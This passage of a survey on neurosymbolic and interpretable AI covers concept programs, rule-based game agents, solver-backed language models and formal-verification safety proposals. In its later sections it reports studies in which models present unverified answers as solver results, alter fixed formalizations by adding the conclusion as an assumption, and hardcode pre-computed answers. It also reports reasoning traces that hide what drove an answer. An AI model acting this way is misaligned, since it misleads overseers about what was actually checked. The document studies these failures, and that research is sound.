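(n<sub>pos</sub> / N<sub>pos</sub>) × n<sub>pos</sub> / (n<sub>pos</sub> + n<sub>neg</sub>)

where n<sub>pos</sub> and n<sub>neg</sub> are the numbers of positive and negative images that contain it, and N<sub>pos</sub> is the number of positive images. Suppose there are six images of each kind. If candles appear in all six positive images and three negative ones, their weight is 1 × 6/9, or about 0.67. If a birthday cake appears in all six positive images and one negative one, its weight is about 0.86.

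The result is a short program that a person can read. In one task, the program checked whether the image contained a round object, which was the right rule. When the researchers asked the same vision-language model for the rule directly, it gave one about "abundance" and misclassified a test image.

The table gives average accuracy over five collections of tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Asked directly | With a program |
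|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4% | 68.9% |

Using a program raised every model's average score. The gains were largest on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures with several objects and complicated rules. Models asked directly scored 46% to 50% there, no better than guessing, while those with a program scored 66% to 86%. But on the COCOLogic photographs, two of the five models did worse with a program.

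Two models also did slightly worse on Bongard-OpenWorld, a collection in which the researchers found many wrong labels. The search favours rules that fit every example, including the mislabelled ones, whereas a loosely worded rule can work despite such mistakes.

Wüst and colleagues also compared programs with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The model versions used with programs did not do this.

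| Model | COCOLogic, reasoning | COCOLogic, program | CLEVR-Hans3, reasoning | CLEVR-Hans3, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 52.2% | 68.3% | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 81.8% | 78.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 68.3% |

With a program, GPT-5 also generated far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words), about 17,000 on COCOLogic instead of 116,000. Combining the program with a little reasoning gave the best GPT-5 scores, 84.3% and 70.0%.

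Each model ran only once, and CLEVR-Hans3 has just three rules, so GPT-5's small gains could be due to chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help from a search program. Still, the experiment shows that a readable rule can raise accuracy when the model that supplies the concepts is poor at combining them.

### Game players that use named concepts

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to play a game by trial and error, guided by the points it earns. Most agents are neural networks that turn screen images directly into joystick moves. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots that use named concepts to choose their moves.

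A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to use these values to choose a move, and a program then converts the network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, one branch of the tree steers right if the player is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

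The table gives average scores on nine Atari games. In the guided version, the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards for desirable behaviour.

| Game | Neural agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
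| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Even without guidance, the SCoBots did about as well as the neural agents or better. But they had an easier task, because software gave them nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the neural agents had to work from pixels.

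The neural agents were also weaker than they could have been. These tests used a version of the games that sometimes repeats the previous move at random. On an older version, neural agents scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix. Delfosse and colleagues did not report SCoBot scores for that version, so the results don't show that SCoBots can match neural agents at their best.

#### The wrong paddle

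In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the player has to move its paddle to meet the ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot and found that the agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down with the ball after a short delay, so their vertical positions had a correlation of over 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

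The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played. The scores of the SCoBot and of ordinary neural agents fell to about the level of random moves, so the neural agents had apparently learned the same trick. A popular method for explaining neural agents highlights the parts of the screen that influence a move. It had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were playing sensibly.

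To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new SCoBot could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible paddle.

#### Mixing rules with a network

Written rules are less useful for fast, precise movements such as dodging a coconut. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore run a set of rules and a neural network side by side. The probability of each move is

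β × network's probability + (1 − β) × rules' probability

In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, other readable rules raise β when a monkey or coconut is close and lower it when nothing is nearby. A language model wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights.

The researchers withheld some facts from the language model, including that the player can punch monkeys. The rules then give punching a probability of 0, but the network can still learn to punch. If β is 0.8 and the network gives punching a probability of 0.7, the combined probability is 0.56.

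In the next table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is a human's score. DQN and PPO are neural agents, and NUDGE is an earlier agent that acts only by rules.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBot | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

Rules alone beat both neural agents on Kangaroo, which has few enemies, but did very badly on the other two games. BlendRL, which combines rules with a neural network, did best on all three, although it also had knowledge about the games that the neural agents lacked. When the researchers removed the enemies or obstacles, the neural agent PPO scored 0 on every game, while BlendRL still earned points. In Seaquest, PPO had learned to shoot sharks but never to surface for oxygen.

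BlendRL's extra accuracy makes it harder to interpret. When a monkey approaches, a person can see that the network has taken control, but not why it selected the punch.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that rules for individual joystick moves soon become too complex to read. In their system, rules choose a skill, such as shooting enemies or surfacing for oxygen, and a separate neural network carries it out. They report that these agents are competitive with ordinary neural ones. In one version, several rules can apply at once and a learned score decides between them. If oxygen is low and a shark is close, for example, a person can see which skills were possible but not why the agent chose one of them.

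### Puzzles without a neural network

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built AlexNot to see how far a program could get without a neural network. It searches for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids with few errors. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and selects among them. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search. Anyone can read the resulting programs.

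AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. Each took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, lists scores of 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% for the top three entries in its 2025 contest, at $0.20 per puzzle. However, those entries were tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot's developers could study the public ones.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC can't.

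Both results are far below those of the best general models. ARC Prize put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The test sets differ, so the 82-point gap between Astra and AlexNot is approximate, but no plausible difference between the sets could explain most of it. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic search can make a readable contribution using little compute, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

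Having a language model write readable programs does not guarantee success either. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes about three months of work by Trelis on that approach, which ended with a score of 1.67% on a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps partly private.

### What causes the gaps?

Missing concepts are the best-documented cause of lost accuracy. AnyBottle first took its concepts for skin lesions from a sparse autoencoder trained on general web images, and the model was 12.4 points less accurate than the black box. After the researchers adapted the autoencoder to skin images, the loss fell to 2.2 points, so poorly suited concepts had caused about ten points of it.

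A concept can also be in the vocabulary but missing from the descriptions. On CLEVR-Hans3, an InternVL3 model proposed "small" and "large" as relevant properties but often left them out when it described an image. Because Wüst and colleagues could read the programs, they were able to fix this by adding a function that asked for each object's size, and accuracy rose from about 74% to 96%. With Qwen3-VL, reading the programs also let them remove two colours that happened to match the examples but had nothing to do with the rule, which raised accuracy by 13.3 points.

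The evidence on perception errors is less complete. Kimi-VL gave badly formatted descriptions in about 13% of COCOLogic cases, which may partly explain why using a program made its results worse there. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poor object detector by hiding 5% of objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. Scores fell noticeably only in Kangaroo, but the agents in that test chose their moves with a neural network, which may cope with errors better than a decision tree. In robotics, failures can come from movement instead, as in Duggan and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment.

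Wüst and colleagues found that the search program in Vision-Language Programs was better at working out rules from image descriptions than a language model given the same descriptions. But a search can only be as precise as its examples allow. For the concept "carrying a surfboard", 20 images led to the rule "someone is holding something", which fitted 96% of the examples. With 100 images, the rule included holding, walking and a surfboard.

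AlexNot receives the exact colour of every cell, so it can't misread its input as an image model can. Its failures must come mostly from missing concepts or limited search, but these are hard to separate because a program can often build a missing concept out of simpler ones, which makes the rule longer. With 20 building blocks, there are 3.2 million sequences of five steps but about 10 trillion sequences of ten. The search can therefore fail on a puzzle that would be easy with the right concept, even though the program's language can express the solution.

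SCoBots had a similar problem when Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance, leaving only the objects' positions. The decision trees did worse on six of the nine games, while agents that kept their neural network did clearly worse on only one. The network could calculate the distances itself, but a tree that compares one value at a time can only approximate them with many extra branches.

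## Can formal reasoning make language models easier to inspect?

General language models have the best scores on puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2, but nobody can tell from their internal numbers how they reach an answer. One way to make their answers easier to check is to have the model only translate the question into logic or code. A solver, which is a program that reasons with formal statements, then derives the answer and can record its steps.

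Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, built an early system of this kind. It has three stages:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal language. For a shelf of five books, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue > yellow, where each is a whole number from 1 to 5.
2. A solver derives the answer. If it can't run the translation, the language model receives the error message and tries again.
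3. A language model or a simple program puts the result back into ordinary words.

Using 2023 models, Logic-LM scored on average 18.4% higher than step-by-step reasoning in words. Pan and colleagues guarantee that its reasoning is faithful, but only if the first stage, called formalisation, is correct. Most of the problems occur at that stage.

### A refund and the word "unless"

Suppose a shop's policy is "refunds within 30 days unless the item was opened". Let W mean that the customer asks within 30 days, O that the customer has opened the item, and R that the shop owes a refund. The shop means

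R ⇔ (W ∧ ¬O)

Logic textbooks often translate "P unless Q" as "P or Q". A language model that applied this to the two conditions would write

R ⇔ (W ∨ O)

A customer bought a kettle ten days ago, opened it and wants the money back. From the second rule, the solver reasons as follows:

1. The customer is asking within 30 days.
2. Therefore the customer is asking within 30 days or has opened the item.
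3. The shop owes a refund exactly when one of those two things is true.
4. Therefore the shop owes a refund.

The answer is wrong because step 3 is not the shop's policy, even though every step is valid and the record accurately shows what the solver did.

A third translation, (W ∧ ¬O) → R, follows the wording literally. It requires a refund for unopened items when W is true and doesn't specify what happens in any other case.

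| Within 30 days | Opened | "and not" | "or" | Strictly literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | refund | refund | refund |
| yes | yes | no refund | refund | undecided |
| no | no | no refund | no refund | undecided |
| no | yes | no refund | refund | undecided |

Most shoppers would take the policy to rule out a refund for the kettle, but the sentence doesn't state this explicitly, so a formaliser has to decide whether to add it.

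The formal version made the mistake easy to find but did not prevent it. A shop manager who knows no logic can look down the "or" column and see that it pays out for opened items no matter how much time has passed.

### Solvers against step-by-step reasoning

Whether a solver improves accuracy depends on what makes the question hard. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house and owns which pet, it scored 28% by reasoning in words and 72% by writing constraints for a solver. On questions about what follows from a set of facts in natural language, using a solver lowered its score from 82% to 27%. The puzzles state every rule but need a long search. The questions about facts need little search but rely on background knowledge that readers take for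 granted and the solver lacks.

Newer reasoning models can do much of the search themselves. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) gave scheduling tasks and zebra puzzles to four such models, including GPT-5. The models did worse when they wrote a program than when they reasoned directly in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers also examined programs that ran but gave a wrong answer or none, and found that most contained a wrongly written constraint, such as a start time entered as an end time, which a solver can't detect.

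*SymbolLKG* (2026) reports better results for solvers. Across five sets of logic problems, step-by-step reasoning averaged 70% accuracy, Logic-LM 74% and a newer translation system 79%. On puzzles from law school admission tests, the newer system raised accuracy from 35% to 58%. But the starting score of 35% suggests that the language model was fairly weak, and weak models have the most to gain from a solver.

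#### Who translates the law?

Tax is a more practical test, because a taxpayer may have to show an auditor how they arrived at a figure. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 invented cases and nine lightly edited sections of US tax law. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

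| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned in words | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Reasoned in words twice, and both answers had to match | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| Translated the law and the case into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translated only the case, using people's translation of the law | 86 | 9 | 5 |

When GPT-5 translated everything into formal logic, it made fewer mistakes than when it reasoned in words, mainly because it often gave no answer. Reasoning twice in words and comparing the results led to even fewer mistakes and left fewer questions unanswered, so a system doesn't need formal logic to detect when it shouldn't answer.

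The best result came when people translated the law into formal rules and GPT-5 only had to turn each taxpayer's circumstances into facts, using five similar cases as examples. Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost per taxpayer in penalties, overpaid tax and human help when the system gave no answer. Reasoning in words would cost about $299, although this figure is very uncertain, compared with $123 when a model translated both the law and the facts, and $16 with the hand-translated law. These estimates exclude the labour of translating the law by hand, which is needed only once for each version of the law, and experts can check the translation before anyone relies on it.

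Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue for a similar division of labour: people write the program and a general model supplies its inputs. They compared this with neurosymbolic systems trained for each task. The general models were 39 percentage points better at inferring family relationships from text and 15 points better at answering questions about pictures of objects. They were 11 to 31 points worse at adding handwritten digits, evaluating handwritten formulas and identifying leaves. Some of that deficit is misleading, because the trained leaf classifier often identified the species correctly from leaf features that people said were not in the photograph.

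#### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Contracts are harder to formalise than the tidied tax cases. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether a statement follows from the clause, contradicts it or does neither. They first relabelled 400 examples according to strict logic. In 89 of them, the statement neither followed from the clause nor contradicted it, although the original labels had treated it as doing one or the other.

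One clause, for example, covers all information regardless of the form of disclosure. Most readers would conclude that it covers spoken information, but under the strict labels that doesn't follow, because the clause doesn't state that speech is a form of disclosure. Even two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of labels.

The table shows accuracy for three methods. In the second, the language model wrote a logical translation and then predicted the answer a solver would reach. In the third, a real solver, Z3, ran the translation.

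| Model | Plain answer | Model reasons over logic | Z3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Only Claude did better with the solver than with a plain answer, and every model was less accurate with the solver than when it reasoned over the logic itself. Part of this gap arose because some programs never ran, including 29% of Llama's programs but none of Claude's.

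The second column shows a more serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning. In at least 15% of cases, every language model presented a definite answer as the solver's result when Z3, run on the same formulas, gave "neither". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Logical symbols followed by a conclusion are a derivation only if a program carried out the steps, but they can look like one even when no program did.

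All these models are at least several months old. Newer ones probably make fewer translation errors, but they also reason better in words, so it is hard to guess which method has improved more.

### How often does translation change the meaning?

*FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a formalisation of an argument can be unfaithful:

- **Error induction:** the argument is valid, but its formal version is false.
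- **Silent correction:** the argument is invalid, but its formal version is true.
- **Semantic drift:** neither of these happens, but the formal version still means something different.

The third category is needed because a translation can correctly reflect whether an argument is valid and still be useless. For example, a translator that turned every valid argument into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would never make the first two errors.

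Silently correcting errors during translation is especially harmful when the purpose is to find them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but about 19% of incorrect steps (22 of 117). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, and Lean rejected the translated statement. The language model then revised the statement until Lean accepted it, which removed the mistake, even though the model had been instructed to preserve such mistakes. Logic-LM also revises its translations in response to error messages, so it may have the same weakness.

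A translation that Lean accepts can still be badly wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 formal statements that had failed a check of their meaning. The statements came from seven systems, and reviewers confirmed that 132 were translation errors. Many were plain mistakes, such as statements that are true regardless of the theorem's content.

Others are easy to miss. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means roughly that some point in the set is at least as high as all the others. Swapping two phrases gives "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed. The faithful version also has to add that the set is not empty, which the English sentence leaves out, so a word-for-word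 translation would be wrong here, as it was for the refund policy.

To locate such errors, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, match each phrase of the original with the corresponding part of the formal version and label each match separately. Their benchmark has 4,982 of these matches. They also made a set of items that lack the context needed to judge them, just as you can't tell whether a torn box counts as "opened" without the shop's definition. OpenAI's Astra recognised only 28.2% of these items as undecidable. A language model that checks translations may therefore give a verdict when it should ask for the missing context.

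#### Do models cheat to get a proof?

A language model that writes both the translation and the proof could mistranslate the problem to make the proof easier. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. They found no systematic cheating when one model did both steps in a single pass. Even when told to prove a particular answer, the models usually reported failure if the answer didn't follow.

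The results changed when the researchers fixed the translation before asking for the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an assumption to the fixed translation, and the most common addition was the conclusion it had to prove. A program can find these additions by comparing the fixed translation with the version in the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start. The comparison can't reveal this mistake because both versions contain it.

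### What a policy checker verifies

Amazon already sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. A language model turns the policy document into variables and rules, which the customer can review and test. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

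*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes a similar process and a way to generate training examples for the translator. A language model extracts rules from a policy, invents questions and answers that fit them, and translates each pair into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers.

The solver can prove that the translated answer agrees with the translated rules. It can't verify four other things:

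- that the rules mean what the policy document means
- that the translated answer means what the chatbot wrote
- that the customer told the truth about the kettle
- that the policy is fair or legal

If the shop's rule contained the mistaken "or", the checker would approve a refund for the opened kettle and reject the correct refusal. Marra and colleagues note more generally that a guarantee covers what a user wants only if the formal specification captures it.

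Amazon's service reduces the second risk by making several translations and reporting when they differ. This catches random errors, but not a misreading that all the translations share. Amazon advertises accuracy of "up to 99%", but a shop can't infer from that figure how often the service would misread the shop's policy. To find out, the shop would have to test cases whose answers it already knows, beginning with the four rows of the refund table.

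### Formal records and written reasoning

Most people who want to know how a current model reached an answer read its reasoning in ordinary language, which can express things that are awkward to formalise. For example, a model can write that the customer probably only opened the outer box, or that the policy seems to assume an undamaged item, without anyone first having to define "probably" or "seems".

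A model's written reasoning may not show what led to its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. The reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers have found that corrupting a model's written reasoning sometimes leaves its answer unchanged.

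A solver's record lists the steps that actually produced the answer. Jurayj and colleagues give this as a main reason, apart from accuracy, to use a solver for tax. But the record begins only after the language model has translated the problem, and the model may have done the important reasoning in doing so.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often this happens. They told three reasoning models to write a program that would solve the problem, rather than solve it themselves, then read the models' written reasoning with the help of another language model. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the models tried or ruled out possible answers before writing the program. Most programs still computed the answer from scratch, so the models' earlier effort was only wasted.

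About 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the written reasoning, and 47 of these just printed the answer. If a scheduling program only prints "Tuesday, 10:30", its formal record does not show how that time was chosen. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, while 32% of the programs that searched for the answer still got it right. When the answer in the reasoning was right, testing the output could not distinguish the two kinds of program.

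A warning in the prompt cut such solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the values cut it by 97% without reducing accuracy. The researchers replaced names and times with placeholders such as Person1 and T1 and supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the model couldn't print a meeting time it hadn't been given. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated neatly from its structure, and the researchers tried it on only two scheduling tasks.

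Written reasoning can also expose errors that are hard to see in the formal record. One question that Kim and colleagues studied was about "a design by Max", but DeepSeek-R1 formalised the phrase as a design that Max adores. The formal proof looked normal, and a language model acting as judge missed the error, but DeepSeek-R1 had stated the odd interpretation in its written reasoning. An inspector should therefore read both records, the written one to see how the model interpreted the question and the formal one to see what follows from that interpretation.

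### Putting concepts inside a language model

In the systems so far, the logic is outside the language model, but a few researchers want to build it in. In *CLMN*, Yibo Yang (2025) added a concept layer to four small, older language models that predict the rating of a restaurant review. The layer marks concepts such as food, service and noise as positive, negative or unknown. A reasoning layer then uses fuzzy logic to combine the concepts into a rule for each prediction.

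| Language model | Accuracy without concepts | Final prediction | Prediction from rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| RoBERTa | 71.2% | 71.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-2 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| LSTM | 47.5% | 47.2% | 38.1% |

Using concepts seems to reduce accuracy very little, but the final prediction comes from the language model's ordinary features and a long list of numbers for each concept, like those in concept embedding models. The rules aren't used for that prediction. They produce a separate one that is 1 to 9 points less accurate than the final one. A reader who sees "good food, too noisy, therefore three stars" learns how the rules lead to three stars, which may not be why the model gave that rating.

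The rules may not depend much on the meaning of the concepts either. When Yang trained the BERT version without any concept labels, only 26% of its concept values were right, but the rules alone reached 67.3%, slightly more than with the labels. The rules must have been using other information in the lists of numbers that represent the concepts, which is the same leakage problem as in the bird photographs.

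#### Checkpoints before an action

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, a conference paper from September 2026, Xiaocong Yang argues that explaining a model afterwards is too late once it can take actions such as paying out money. Yang proposes instead that the computation leading to an output pass through several symbolic checkpoints. Each checkpoint must have a meaning that people can read without extra tools, and changing its value must change what follows.

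In the paper's example, a system handles a customer's refund request and one checkpoint holds the refund amount. The company can check that value and correct it before the system acts, while the rest of the computation stays neural.

Yang argues against using only one checkpoint, because an inspector could then see that something had gone wrong but not which step caused it. Yang also argues against making every part of the model readable. The model could then represent far fewer concepts, because neural networks save space by storing many concepts in overlapping patterns.

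The paper makes these arguments without reporting any experiments. It lists three unsolved problems: nobody has a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general language model, existing ways of joining the two parts work only for particular tasks, and it is unclear which knowledge belongs in which part. A refund amount is also an unusually easy checkpoint to verify, because anyone can compare it with the receipt. A checkpoint called "customer is acting honestly" could have all the grounding and leakage problems that affect "red light" and "curved beak".

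### Safety proposals built on a model of the world

Two well-known proposals in AI safety would use explicit knowledge to control powerful systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the first in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
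- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model describes how switching decisions affect the current in each line, and the specification sets a maximum current for each line. The system may act only if the verifier can prove that no line will exceed its limit, or that the chance of any line doing so is below some small number. The system can remain a black box, because people inspect the world model and the specification instead.

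Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues made the second proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories that explain what people have observed, and answer questions by averaging over those theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(T) × P(harm | action, T)

Here T is a theory and P(T) is its probability given the evidence. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 1% risk from some action, while another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 50% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%. If the Scientist AI served as a guard for another system and blocked anything with a risk above 2%, it would block this action, even though the risk is only 1% under the more likely theory.

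A world model detailed enough to be useful may be too large for anyone to read. Cyc fell short of common sense even with 30 million assertions, and a system that acts in the wider world would have to predict how people, markets and diseases respond. Andrew Dickson also argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the world, and that nobody can measure the present state of the world precisely enough to apply such a model to the most serious threats.

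Supporters reply that work can begin in limited domains, such as an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models. They also argue that a model can be simple if it is cautious. For example, it can allow for any demand for electricity within a wide range instead of predicting tomorrow's exact demand. The proof then holds as long as the true demand falls in that range, but the verifier will reject many actions that would have been safe.

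Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help write the world model, which people would then audit. Most statements in a world model are assumptions, so auditors would have to compare them with the world. A program couldn't check them the way it could check the steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would keep several theories and account for its own uncertainty, so it wouldn't rely on one correct model. People could also ask it about particular risks instead of reading every theory. But a neural network would estimate the probabilities and answer the questions, so users would again have to trust something they can't read.

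Both papers argue for a design, but neither reports a working system. The replies are most convincing for the electricity grid, where engineers can measure the current in every line and state in one sentence what must not happen. They are least convincing for a general assistant, because "harm" would have to be formally defined for everything the assistant might do, and even a one-line refund policy has three plausible translations.
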